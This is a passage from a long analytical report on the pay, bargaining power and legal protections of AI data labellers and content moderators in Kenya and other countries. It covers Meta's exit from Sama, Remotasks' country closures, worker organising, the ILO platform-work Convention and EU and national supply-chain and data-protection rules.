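Under the formula, an elasticity of 0.1 means that workers get 9 per cent of the value they produce. A summary of the Mechanical Turk research from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the share at less than 20 per cent. Neither number measures what data workers lose. Caldwell and colleagues distinguish between having wage-setting power and using it, and warn that it is hard to infer one from the other. An employer may pay more to get careful work, or because a minimum wage requires it. A researcher who needs 500 pictures labelled probably doesn't work out the most profitable price. For comparison, *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy* (Fisher, 2025) estimates that Uber's market power lowers drivers' earnings by 15 per cent.

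*Who benefits from online gig economy platforms?* (2025), however, found that online workers keep a substantial share of the gains from their work, because clients find it hard to search for workers and the workers differ from one another. It also estimated that applying traditional employment rules to these platforms would reduce hiring and leave even the workers worse off. These findings fit a freelance designer, or a doctor who writes test cases, better than they fit a labeller, because a labelling platform typically fixes the price and treats everyone who passes its test as interchangeable.

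None of these studies covered a contractor's office in Nairobi. But with 40,000 applicants on file and few other jobs nearby, Sama probably had considerable power over wages too. If so, pay could rise somewhat without reducing employment, because in the basic monopsony model the employer pays less and hires fewer people than it would under competition. If pay rises above the ceiling, however, the workers risk losing the whole project.

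### Meta's exit from Sama

*IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) reports that Meta's relationship with Sama began in 2017 with a labelling contract that employed about 1,500 people. The relationship broke down soon after the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported in February 2026 on what labellers saw in recordings from Meta's camera glasses.

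The workers had seen people undressing, using the toilet, having sex and handling bank details. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* reports that nobody had anonymised the footage before it reached them. They had no way to flag a clip they thought someone had filmed without consent, and they risked their jobs if they refused to label it. Meta had sold more than seven million pairs of the glasses in 2025, so the story worried many customers. Britain's data protection regulator wrote to Meta in early March, and an American law firm sued on behalf of buyers, who had seen the glasses advertised as "designed for privacy".

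On 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that most of them worked on the programme that Meta had ended. ITWeb's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts* described their work as both moderation and labelling, but Associated Press (2026) reported that Sama had already stopped moderating for Meta, which agrees with what Sama announced in 2023.

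The workers got six days' notice, which left very little time for consultation. Equidem asked the government to investigate whether Sama had met its duties. The short notice doesn't prove that Sama underpaid anyone, because Kenyan law lets an employer pay a month's wages instead of giving a month's notice.

Meta said it made the decision because Sama "don't meet our standards", but would not say which ones. Sama said it was surprised and that nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of punishing the workers for speaking out and of enforcing "standards of secrecy". If the standard was confidentiality, Meta could describe as quality control the same decision that Wambalo calls retaliation. A client has good reason to object when workers talk about private recordings, but these workers were telling the public that strangers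 were watching the recordings.

Equidem argues that Meta left to avoid being held accountable as the moderators' lawsuits moved towards trial. This is less convincing as the main reason, because Meta had kept sending labelling work to Sama after becoming a defendant in 2022, and leaving didn't end the lawsuits. The privacy scandal fits the timing better. Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed its investigation 16 days before the redundancy notices, and HapaKenya suggests that Meta may have wanted to distance itself from the place where people had reviewed the footage. However, the regulator can still investigate what happened there.

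Sama's country head, Annepeace Alwala, gave the most ordinary explanation, that client programmes change and that this is standard in the industry. That explanation can't be ruled out. Records of when Meta decided to leave would help settle the matter, as would knowing whether another contractor now labels the same kind of footage. If one does, it would be hard to argue that Meta no longer needed the work.

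There is no sign that Sama's workers had demanded higher pay, so a model based only on wages doesn't explain the exit. The model also needs a term for any trouble the site causes the client that moving would end, such as bad publicity or legal costs. If this trouble costs the client 30 cents per hour of work, the ceiling in the starting example drops from $2.40 to $2.10. Workers who talk to journalists may win public support but also become more expensive to keep. Leaving can also bring bad publicity, as Meta found when people accused it of retaliation, and this adds to the cost of moving.

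Whichever explanation was right, the people laid off had to find other income. WageIndicator reported in June that many were planning to try other platforms or leave Nairobi because they could no longer support themselves. Vota notes that the encouraging results on former Sama employees' earnings came from people who had left one at a time. Nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills start looking for work in the same month. Vota also criticises development funders for promoting impact sourcing without accounting for the risk that a client would leave. One of those funders, the Rockefeller Foundation, pledged nearly $100 million to digital jobs in Africa in 2013.

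Clients could be made to pay for that risk. If Meta had owed each of the 1,108 workers three months of Sama's lowest salary when it left, the total would have been about $790,000. In the starting example, an exit payment of that size would raise the cost of moving by $714 per worker and the ceiling by 48 cents an hour. Severance that only the contractor pays raises neither, because it adds nothing to the client's cost of leaving.

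### Moderation moves to Ghana

Sama's office handled most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). A strike there could have stopped most of that work, which gave the moderators some bargaining power until Meta moved the contract to Majorel.

In April 2025 the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Majorel was running a moderation site for Meta in Accra, Ghana, with about 150 moderators. Some had come from other African countries and brought their language skills with them. Base pay started at about 1,300 cedis (roughly $85) a month, and bonuses could raise total pay to several times that. Majorel's owner, Teleperformance, replied that its moderators earned many times Ghana's minimum wage once allowances were included.

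The Teleperformance employee in Kenya whose contract became public had a salary of about $232 plus a bonus. Base pay in Accra was much lower, but total pay may not have been. These figures don't show that Meta moved the work to save on wages, and the move came while it was fighting the Kenyan moderators in court. If Meta hoped to avoid similar claims by moving, it didn't avoid them for long. By the time of the reports, lawyers were preparing claims for moderators in Ghana, who described depression, insomnia and drug use much as moderators in Nairobi had.

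### Remotasks switches off whole countries

A labour platform can leave even more easily. When Scale AI's platform Remotasks closed to workers in Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and some other countries in March 2024, it had no offices to close and no redundancy pay to provide, because it treated the workers as self-employed. In the model, its cost of moving was close to zero, so workers in any one country could bargain for almost nothing above what workers elsewhere would accept.

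Pay on Remotasks had been falling long before that. Ephantus Kanyugi told Arets that he earned $10 to $20 an hour when he joined in 2020. He gave up his office job and worked 16 hours a day on the platform. As more people signed up, his pay dropped to $2 for three hours' work, or about 67 cents an hour. The company could also reject a whole piece of work over one badly labelled image and pay nothing for it. Remotasks could lower his pay without moving the work to another country, because it could give the task to the next person who logged in.

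There is no evidence that Remotasks left because workers had organised or asked for more. Scale AI may have wanted fewer fraudulent accounts, or more specialists and fewer general labellers. The case is therefore a poor test of what happens to workers who make demands, though it does show how little a platform needs to spend to stop operating in a country.

### Organising at a contractor

Fear of losing the client gives contractors their own reason to discourage unions. When Daniel Motaung tried to unionise Facebook moderators in Nairobi in 2019, the contractor, Sama, dismissed him. Sama told him in the dismissal letter that his actions had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk, according to a TIME article that Vota cites. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. The letter is unusually direct evidence that Sama was thinking about the possibility of losing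 Facebook as a client, though it doesn't show that Facebook had threatened to leave.

Four years later, in May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed the African Content Moderators Union. Kenya's Communications Workers' Union supported them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. Richard Mathenge, a co-founder, had been a team leader at Sama. In the documentary *Data Workers Organizing*, he interviews three former colleagues and sets out demands that include living wages, transparent pay, training and chances of promotion.

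Organising workers across contractors makes sense if each contractor can lose its contract, but it makes formal bargaining harder. A Kenyan employer has to recognise a union only if a majority of the relevant employees belong to it. In a workforce of 1,108, the number of people Sama laid off, that would be 555 members. A union with 150 members at several companies has far fewer than that, and it has to replace those who leave when their short contracts end. Even a union with a majority at Sama would now be losing its employer, since the company is in liquidation.

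The union has therefore relied on other methods. Its members helped map the industry and used data protection law to obtain their contracts, and former moderators have sued Meta. These methods don't require the contractor to recognise the union and, unlike a strike, can continue after the client has left.

### The Data Labelers Association and CloudFactory

Kanyugi and nine other data workers formed a collective at the end of 2023. They wanted a trade union but found it difficult to start one in Kenya, so in early 2025 they founded the Data Labelers Association instead. An association can accept people whom a platform calls self-employed, but it can't make an employer bargain.

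The founders had trained thousands of labellers and still had their contact details, which helped them reach 800 members within a few months. Most kept their membership secret because they feared the platforms would punish them. By June 2026 the association had 1,100 members, and Kanyugi said it had met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months. This suggests that many more people want training or advice than are ready to join.

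The association demands better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to harsh nondisclosure agreements, Koebler reported. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, in a Nairobi park, to recruit members and help them tell their stories. It is also working with government ministries and a human rights organisation to draft a code of conduct for employers, which would include sick leave and maternity leave.

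The association's clearest reported gain is at CloudFactory, Kanyugi's former employer. In 2025 he said the company was willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses. A year later it was offering three- and six-month contracts, which WageIndicator credited to the attention the association had attracted. WageIndicator may well be right, but the account comes from the association and its research partner, and a contractor may also lengthen contracts to keep trained workers. It is unclear whether CloudFactory also raised pay or covered travel expenses.

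Travel money could matter a great deal. Kanyugi used to earn about $180 a month at CloudFactory and spend about $80 of it getting to work. Refunding his fares would have raised what he had left after travel by 80 per cent, from about $100 to $180. A contractor can afford a few improvements like this without raising its price enough to drive a client away. A six-month contract is still short, and it doesn't oblige the client to stay that long.

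### Organising across borders

Workers who have little bargaining power because another site is cheaper can try to organise both sites. In April 2025, unions from nine countries, including Kenya, Ghana, Turkey, Colombia and the Philippines, met in Nairobi and launched the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators with UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions. They want the same protections at every contractor and want technology companies to take responsibility for conditions throughout their supply chains. Because the alliance includes unions from Kenya, which Meta's moderation left, and Ghana, where it moved, it can in principle make demands in both countries.

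Members still have to win recognition in their own country first. In Turkey, moderators who reviewed TikTok videos for the contractor Telus organised with the union Çağrı-İş, and the union side accused Telus of dismissing people for organising. Turkish law requires a union to have a majority at the workplace before it can bargain, and an employer can delay the process by disputing the figures in court. The workers may then wait years for bargaining to begin, while the client could end their jobs in weeks.

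Claims of retaliation also arise in richer countries and among staff whom platforms employ directly. In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to cut hundreds of moderation and safety jobs in Britain, shortly before staff in London were due to vote on union recognition. The Communication Workers Union accused the company of union-busting. TikTok denied this and said it was reorganising its safety work and making more use of AI. Such cases are hard to interpret because a company's existing plans for cuts may be what gave staff a reason to unionise.

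The alliance's greatest difficulty is covering enough countries. If it won a labour cost of $3.00 an hour at every site in its nine countries, but the client could still find an adequate site in a tenth at $2.00, the ceiling in the starting example would go back to $2.40. A study mapping the African industry found contractors in 43 countries on that continent alone.

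## International and home-country rules that could reach the chain

An alliance of unions in nine countries can't stop a client from moving work to another country. A law that binds the client wherever it outsources work, or a treaty that most countries had ratified, could reduce what the client gains by moving. Several such rules exist, but some cover only platforms, some only work done in Europe, and some only very large companies, so many of them don't cover a moderator employed by a contractor in Nairobi.

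### The ILO's treaty on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour treaties. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the ILO adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against it, and Britain, Argentina and Bangladesh were among the countries that abstained.

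The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) binds only states that ratify it, which must carry it out through their own laws, courts or collective agreements. A labeller in Nairobi couldn't sue Scale AI for breaching the treaty itself. Unions can complain to the ILO about a government that ignores a treaty it has ratified, but the ILO can't fine anyone.

The Convention enters into force twelve months after two countries have registered their ratifications. For each country that ratifies later, it takes effect twelve months after that country registers. No country was reported to have completed this process by early December 2026. Brazil's government had sent the Convention to Congress, where it needs 60 per cent of the votes (Lemos and Carvalho, 2026, *Governo envia ao Congresso proposta de ratificação da Convenção 193 da OIT* ["Government sends Congress proposal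 to ratify ILO Convention 193"]). In Mauritius, unions met the labour minister in September to press for ratification (BWI, *Mauritius*). If two countries registered in January 2027, the Convention would enter into force in January 2028.

The United States is unlikely to ratify the Convention, according to the law firm Littler's *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*. But each country that ratifies it has to apply it to platforms operating in its territory and to people working there, so Kenyan data workers mainly need Kenya to ratify it.

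### What the Convention would give a labeller

The Convention defines a platform as a company that uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work at someone's request. The work can be online or in person, formal or informal, and done by employees or self-employed workers. Human Rights Watch gives data labelling and content moderation as examples of such work. De Stefano, a professor of labour law who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, writes in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026) that a mere job board would not count as a platform.

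The Convention requires governments to ensure that employment status is based mainly on the facts of the work and the pay. The labour lawyer Jeffrey Vogt points out that the French and Spanish texts, which are equally authoritative, use a word closer to "primarily". A labeller whose platform sets the price, times each task and scores the results would have a good argument for being an employee. But the Convention doesn't require governments to presume employment, so the worker may still have to prove it.

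The treaty's pay rules are weaker. Platform workers who are employees must get at least the applicable minimum wage, "if any", and governments need only consider extending this to the self-employed. Vogt calls this distinction the treaty's major compromise. Kenya has no legal minimum for data work, so the pay article would not guarantee any particular wage even to a Kenyan labeller whom a court had declared an employee. Platforms would have to pay what they owe in full and on time, but they may owe nothing for a piece of work if their terms let them reject all of it over one bad image.

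Safety duties cover the self-employed too. Workers may leave a situation that they reasonably believe presents an "imminent and serious danger" to their life or health, and De Stefano thinks such danger includes exposure to harmful content. This right could help a moderator who has a panic attack at the screen, but it is harder to apply to PTSD that builds up over months, when no single video seems dangerous enough to justify stopping. The broader duty to prevent occupational disease may be more useful, because a government could rely on it to limit daily exposure.

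Platforms would also have to tell workers about the software that monitors them. Workers could ask for a written explanation when an automated system makes a decision that seriously harms their access to work, and for a review with "appropriate human involvement" if the system withholds pay or closes their account. These rights might have helped individual Remotasks workers who lost pay to an automatic quality check. They would probably not have helped when Remotasks closed in whole countries, since managers presumably made that decision. The Convention does prohibit closing accounts on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, which De Stefano reads as including arbitrary ones. But a court could well decide that leaving a country is a lawful business decision.

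The article on cross-border work has the most qualifications. Under it, the law of the country where the work is done should "preferably" govern the worker's terms, unless national law or an international agreement provides otherwise, and "taking into account the contractual arrangements". A platform could argue that its standard contract, which sends disputes to a court in California, counts as one of these arrangements. De Stefano replies that another article guarantees workers easy access to remedies, which a labeller with a $200 claim wouldn't have in a court 15,000 kilometres away. According to Human Rights Watch, the ILO had meant to adopt a recommendation with more detailed guidance alongside the treaty but ran out of time. National legislators and courts will therefore have to settle the question.

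### Does it cover a contractor's employee?

The Convention probably does not cover data labellers and content moderators employed in conventional workplaces. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* notes that it formally applies to platforms and not to such workplaces, even if both use similar software to manage people. Such software is common outside platforms. In an OECD survey the paper cites, 90 per cent of American managers and an average of 79 per cent of managers in the European countries surveyed worked at firms with at least one algorithmic management tool.

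A contractor such as Sama could fit the definition of a platform if a court read it literally, because Sama organised paid work at a client's request and software chose each moderator's next item. Alternatively, Meta could be the platform, because it ran the software, and Sama an "intermediary" that supplied the workers. Judge Ongaya reasoned similarly when he called Meta's moderation software a "digital workspace". But on this reading, any call centre with automatic call routing might count as a platform, which few governments can have intended.

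The Convention applies more clearly to intermediaries when a platform is involved, as when vendors supply workers to Microsoft's UHRS. According to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026), governments must define the "joint responsibilities" of platforms and intermediaries. The treaty itself only requires governments to "determine and allocate" their respective responsibilities, so a government that wanted to attract platforms could allocate most of the responsibilities to the intermediary. Kenya's parliament has already voted to do something similar with outsourcing contractors.

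### The EU's rules for platforms

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is stricter. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise, according to the newsletter Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026). Workers also gain the right to human review of significant automated decisions, and platforms must declare work in the country where people do it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

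The directive applies to platforms that organise work performed in the EU, wherever they are headquartered. It therefore does not protect a labeller in Nairobi, even one who works for a Dutch platform.

The directive has had a slow start even in Europe. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, but only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December, and about half of the other 24 countries were debating them (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, based on Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* ["Only four countries met the deadline to protect food couriers, taxi drivers and parcel carriers"]).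 The European Commission can take late countries to court, but workers normally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law.

A presumption of employment also does little for people who are already employed by a subcontractor. In Germany, food delivery platforms use subcontractors to employ couriers. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly, and *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports the idea. Germany has required direct employment in slaughtering and meat cutting since 2021. A government could apply the same rule to hazardous content moderation, but it would cover only moderators within its borders, and a client could respond by sending the work abroad.

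### Due diligence after the Omnibus changes

Due-diligence laws start from the client. A company has to look for human rights abuses in its supply chain, try to prevent them and help to remedy those it causes. The EU adopted a directive of this kind in 2024 and narrowed it substantially in February 2026 through a package of amendments called Omnibus I:

| | As adopted in 2024 | As amended by 2026 |
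|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
| Other companies covered | More than €450 million turnover in the EU | More than €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Companies must comply from | July 2027 to July 2029, largest first | July 2029 |
| Ceiling on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
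| Compensation claims | EU rule on when companies are liable | National law decides |

This is the only one of these European laws that clearly applies to an American client for work done in Kenya. Meta earns far more in the EU than the threshold of €1.5 billion a year. An AI developer with €500 million in EU sales would have been covered by the original directive but no longer is. Sama was always too small to be covered, but a client can have duties towards a contractor's workers even if the contractor isn't covered.

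The directive's protected rights include safe working conditions, a living wage for employees and a living income for the self-employed. It avoids two of the Convention's gaps because it doesn't depend on whether Kenya has a minimum wage or on how a platform classifies its workers. Companies may also have to change their purchasing practices. A client that requires a contractor to pay a living wage but offers a price too low to cover it would have trouble showing that it had acted appropriately.

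A national regulator in the EU will enforce these duties, and workers or unions can send it their concerns. The amendments made it harder for workers to win compensation. The original directive would have made European courts apply its liability rule even when foreign law otherwise governed the case. Now a court in Dublin or Paris will usually have to apply the law of the place where the injury happened, which for a moderator in Nairobi is Kenyan law. If Kenya frees clients from claims by a contractor's workers, the moderator could lose in Europe for the same reason as at home.

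Companies can also concentrate on the parts of their supply chains where serious harm is most likely. That could help moderators, whose injuries are well documented, but not people in a WhatsApp chain whom the client doesn't know about. Member states have until July 2028 to put the directive into national law.

### The French and German laws

France and Germany already have their own supply-chain laws. The French duty of vigilance law of 2017 covers companies based in France that have at least 5,000 employees there, or 10,000 worldwide, counting staff at their subsidiaries. These companies must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses by their subsidiaries and established suppliers. Anyone with a legitimate interest, such as a union, can send a formal notice to a company that falls short. If the company still doesn't comply after three months, a court can order it to. Victims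 can also claim damages for harm that a proper plan would have prevented.

American AI companies have far too few staff in France for the law to cover them. It does cover Teleperformance, which has its headquarters in Paris and employs hundreds of thousands of people worldwide, so the law reaches the contractor's parent company instead of the client. If the notice that the CGT union and two Kenyan organisations sent in September 2026 relies on this law, the three groups can go to court from December.

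A court that ruled against Teleperformance might not order specific protections for moderators. In December 2023 a Paris court told the postal company La Poste to improve its vigilance plan, including its checks on subcontractors, but declined to prescribe particular measures. A similar ruling might lead Teleperformance to assess the risks in Nairobi better without limiting how many hours moderators spend on violent videos.

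The German law covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. It has applied to the largest of them since 2023 and to the rest since 2024. These companies must check their direct suppliers regularly, but must examine companies further down the chain only when they have concrete signs of a violation. A German car maker that buys street-scene labels from a contractor in Nairobi would have duties towards that contractor's employees. If the contractor passes the work on to a platform, the car maker may not have to examine the platform until someone complains.

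An injured worker can complain to the regulator, which can fine the largest companies up to 2 per cent of annual turnover. The law creates no new right to compensation, though a German union or charity can bring a worker's existing claim to court. In September 2025 the German government proposed ending the companies' annual reporting requirement and fining only serious violations. Both countries must also align their laws with the EU directive by 2028, and may raise their thresholds when they do.

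### Data-protection law as a labour tool

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has already brought some benefit to moderators in Africa. It gives people the right to get a copy of the data a company holds about them, normally within a month, and to receive some of it in a reusable form. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover for ignoring these rights, and complaining to a regulator is free.

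Tighanimine and colleagues helped five workers, three from Teleperformance and two from Sama, request the data their employers held on them. The workers first listed the data they remembered their employer collecting, then asked the company to confirm that it held data on them. They followed up with a detailed request based on their lists and the company's privacy policy. When the company withheld something, they wrote again, up to three times. A sociologist went through the files with each worker separately, so that nobody had to show private records to the others.

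Both companies first refused, saying that Kenyan law applied. They released some data after the workers pointed to the companies' European operations. Teleperformance at first sent one of its workers only its data retention policy. It later sent all three a link to their payslips, but two no longer had working passwords and the third couldn't download anything. Teleperformance also acknowledged that it had held appraisals, attendance records and camera footage, and that it deletes these 12 or 20 months after deactivating a former employee's account. Moderators who fall ill and sue two years after leaving may therefore find that their attendance records no longer exist.

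Sama sent much more, sorted into folders of personal details, employment records, contracts and background checks. But one worker's files lacked every payslip, a performance rating and a page of the nondisclosure agreement that contained eight of its 17 clauses. The worker got the missing page only after a second request. The other worker's files included a document with both a performance rating of zero and notice of a raise of 1,400 shillings. This worker's job description listed "cultural awareness of political and social situations" but did not include the words "content moderation" or any mention of disturbing material. Such a document could help moderators in court if their employer argued that they had known what they were agreeing to.

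The method works best against companies with a real presence in Europe. For workers outside the EU, the GDPR generally applies only if the company's use of their data is connected with the activities of an office in the EU. That connection is easier to argue for a company run from Paris than for a contractor with only a sales office in Amsterdam. Tighanimine and colleagues read the regulation more broadly, arguing that it applies to any organisation whose data flows into or out of the EU. Sama and Teleperformance gave way without a ruling from a court or regulator, so another company could still contest whether the GDPR applies.

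The EU right of access to personal data may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. A company could use such a rule to refuse a worker who wants a copy of their contract for a labour claim. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people a similar right, which covers a Nairobi office without any dispute about whether the law applies across borders. Workers can use either law to get evidence for other legal claims.

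### Ratings, codes and purchasing conditions

Companies can accept stricter standards voluntarily. Fairwork scores them on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Sama made 24 policy changes during its first assessment, according to Tighanimine and colleagues, so a rating can lead a company that wants a good score to improve. But Fairwork can't make a company cooperate, and Sama kept Fairwork's researchers out of its offices during the next assessment. A contractor's good score doesn't oblige its clients to do anything, and they can still cut the price or leave.

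Some clients adopt codes of conduct for data work. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, recommends paying data workers at least the local living wage, testing tasks before work starts and giving workers a way to raise problems. Google DeepMind has used these guidelines in its research. But the company that adopts a code normally also decides whether anyone has broken it, and a worker who disagrees has nowhere to appeal.

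Purchasing conditions can do more because they determine what the contractor can afford. A client could agree to a price that covers a living wage and paid time for waiting and counselling. It could also agree to limit the hours workers spend on disturbing material and to give several months' notice before it leaves. Outsiders could check these terms if the client published them.

The garment industry has an example of how to make such terms binding. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing companies signed an agreement with two international union federations, one of which was UNI Global Union. The companies promised to negotiate prices that made safe factories affordable and, as long as it was commercially viable, to keep up their orders from their main supplier factories for at least two years. The unions could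 take companies to arbitration. They did, and two companies settled, one of them for $2.3 million. UNI now supports the moderators' alliance, which could ask for a similar agreement, but the clothing companies signed only after a disaster and enormous publicity.

### Three workers in Nairobi

Suppose that three people in Nairobi check the same kind of video. One is employed by a contractor, one works through a platform that treats its workers as self-employed, and a WhatsApp organiser pays the third through M-Pesa. The rules would apply to them roughly as follows:

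| | Contractor's employee | Platform worker | Informal worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention, if Kenya ratifies it | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if there is a platform in the chain |
| EU Platform Work Directive | No | No | No |
| EU due-diligence directive, from July 2029 | If the client or the contractor's parent is large enough | If the client or platform is large enough | Only if the chain leads to a large enough client |
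| French law | If the contractor or client belongs to a large French group | If the platform or client does | Unlikely |
| German law | If the client has 1,000 employees in Germany | If it does, and often only after signs of abuse | Unlikely |
| GDPR access request | If a European office is involved in handling the data | Same | Unlikely |
| Client's code of conduct | Often, but only the client can enforce it | Sometimes | Rarely |

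A worker's legal options depend heavily on which contractor employs them. A Teleperformance worker can request records under the GDPR, and a union can invoke the French law. An employee of a small Kenyan firm with an American client may have neither option and would have to wait until 2029 for the EU directive, which will help only if the client is big enough. Until then, Kenyan employment law, which allows claims for unfair dismissal, offers this worker more than any of the foreign rules.

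Ratifying the Convention would make a bigger difference to platform workers, because Kenyan law currently gives self-employed labellers so few rights. They would gain safety protection, information about the software that manages them and a way to contest some of its decisions, but not a minimum wage. Someone who works for Mindrift can cite its Dutch parent company when requesting data, whereas a platform run entirely from California could more easily refuse such a request.

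The Convention's wording covers the informal worker, because it includes the informal economy and individuals who act as intermediaries, but in practice the worker has to find a company to hold responsible. The M-Pesa records may be the best evidence, since they show who paid, how much and when. A labour inspector could follow the payments to the organiser, and perhaps to the next link in the chain. If the client is a Chinese company with few European sales, none of the European laws would help, and the worker would depend almost entirely on inspectors in Nairobi.

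### Would stricter duties drive the work away?

The usual objection to stricter duties is that clients will respond by buying elsewhere, and people with few other jobs will lose the ones they have. Whether they do depends on where the duty applies. In the earlier example, the client would leave once labour at the current site cost more than $2.40 an hour. Suppose a law requires 61 cents an hour to be set aside for injured moderators, the illustrative amount worked out earlier:

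| | Highest labour cost before the client leaves | Left for pay and everything else |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| Duty at the current site only | $2.40 | $1.79 |
| Duty on the client wherever it buys | $3.01 | $2.40 |

If only Kenya imposed the duty, its workers could have their wages cut to cover it, or lose the project. If the duty applied wherever the client sent the work, moving would not save the 61 cents, and the workers could keep their pay and gain the protection. This is the best argument for common minimum standards. The ILO's founders made a version of it in 1919, when they wrote that a country with inhumane conditions is an obstacle to others that want to improve theirs.

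A common labour standard need not set the same wage everywhere. Requiring that every worker earn $3.00 an hour would remove much of the cost advantage of cheaper countries. A living wage based on local prices would preserve most of that advantage, as would a four-hour daily limit on work with disturbing material.

Duties on clients also carry risks. If labelling becomes more expensive everywhere, clients may buy less of it or automate more. Competitors below the €1.5 billion threshold won't have the same costs. Checking suppliers is also expensive, so a client may prefer two large contractors to ten small ones, and African-owned firms could lose their contracts. The most serious risk is that clients avoid countries with bad reputations altogether. After a 2010 American law made companies investigate whether their minerals financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the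 Congo, some buyers stopped purchasing from the region, and miners with no ties to those groups lost income. For this reason, the EU directive makes suspending a supplier a last resort, but a company can still leave and cite commercial reasons.

There is also evidence that pressure on buyers can raise pay without destroying jobs. The economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse studied Indonesian factories during the 1990s campaigns against sweatshops, which targeted brands such as Nike. They found that wages rose substantially more at the targeted textile, clothing and footwear plants than at other plants, with no significant fall in employment. However, profits fell and small plants became more likely to close. Simple labelling is far easier to move than shoe production, so these findings may be too optimistic for data work unless the duty applies wherever the client moves the work.

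## Is the lack of protection designed?

Better terms for data workers would cost a large client little, so the rarity of such terms needs an explanation. Critics often answer that weak protection is a feature of the business and not a flaw. They may mean that companies want weak protection and arrange for it, that the business couldn't run without it, or that nobody planned it but those who profit from it keep it in place. Each claim needs different evidence:

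| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: companies want weak protection | Messages or testimony showing that a company chose a contract, country or contractor because workers would have fewer rights | The company makes the same choices where workers are well protected |
| Dependence: the business can't run without it | Companies that protect workers properly fail, or their clients leave | Similar companies do well on better terms |
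| Upkeep: those who profit keep it in place | Companies or governments ignore or oppose a cheap remedy | They adopt remedies without outside pressure |

Proof that a company profits from weak protection does little to show intent, because the company would profit whether or not it had planned anything. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this precise:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if intended / chance of it if not)

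Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company intended its workers to have weak protection. The company is about equally likely to profit from weak protection whether or not it intended it, so the profit leaves the estimate at 50 per cent. An internal email asking for a country with weak unions might be 20 times more likely if the company did intend it, which would raise the estimate to about 95 per cent.

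### Tasks too small for a complaint

Some businesses seem to need unequal terms. *The cultural work of microwork* (Irani, 2015) argues this about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks. Amazon first built it to find duplicate product pages in its own shop. Software couldn't do the job, and Amazon wanted to avoid the time and expense of hiring and managing many temporary workers.

Clients on the site can refuse to pay for a task without giving a reason. One large client told Irani that looking at a worker's email costs more than the worker's pay. If the person reading it earns $30 an hour, spending two minutes on a dispute over a five-cent task costs $1, the pay for 20 such tasks. If workers had a right to have a person hear every complaint, such small tasks would be uneconomic, though clients could offer bigger ones. Irani concludes that uneven rights, pay and safety are "not aberrations,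 but rather constitutive" of the roles in high-technology work.

Investors can add to the pressure on a start-up to avoid employing its workers directly. At an industry panel that Irani describes, a venture capitalist said he had hoped he was investing in "a technology company and not a labor company", because the market values technology companies more highly. As an invented example, if investors valued technology companies at eight times their annual revenue and labour companies at one times, a start-up with revenue of $20 million would be worth $160 million as a technology company and $20 million as a labour company. Its owners could lose far more from looking like an employer than from paying higher wages. This matters less to a company like Meta, whose value depends on advertising.

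Other unequal terms on Mechanical Turk were easier to change. The platform let clients filter workers but not the reverse. An employee of a start-up close to Amazon's engineers told Irani that Amazon had little reason to correct this, because workers were plentiful and clients took effort to recruit. Irani and a colleague, Six Silberman, built Turkopticon, a tool that let workers rate clients. Two outsiders were thus able to supply a remedy that Amazon had left out, which is good evidence that Amazon maintained the imbalance.

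### A system without a planner

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied three platforms in Venezuela and a contractor in Argentina, using 210 sets of task instructions and 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. They write that the system "is designed to access a large and cheap labor pool", which sounds like a claim about intent.

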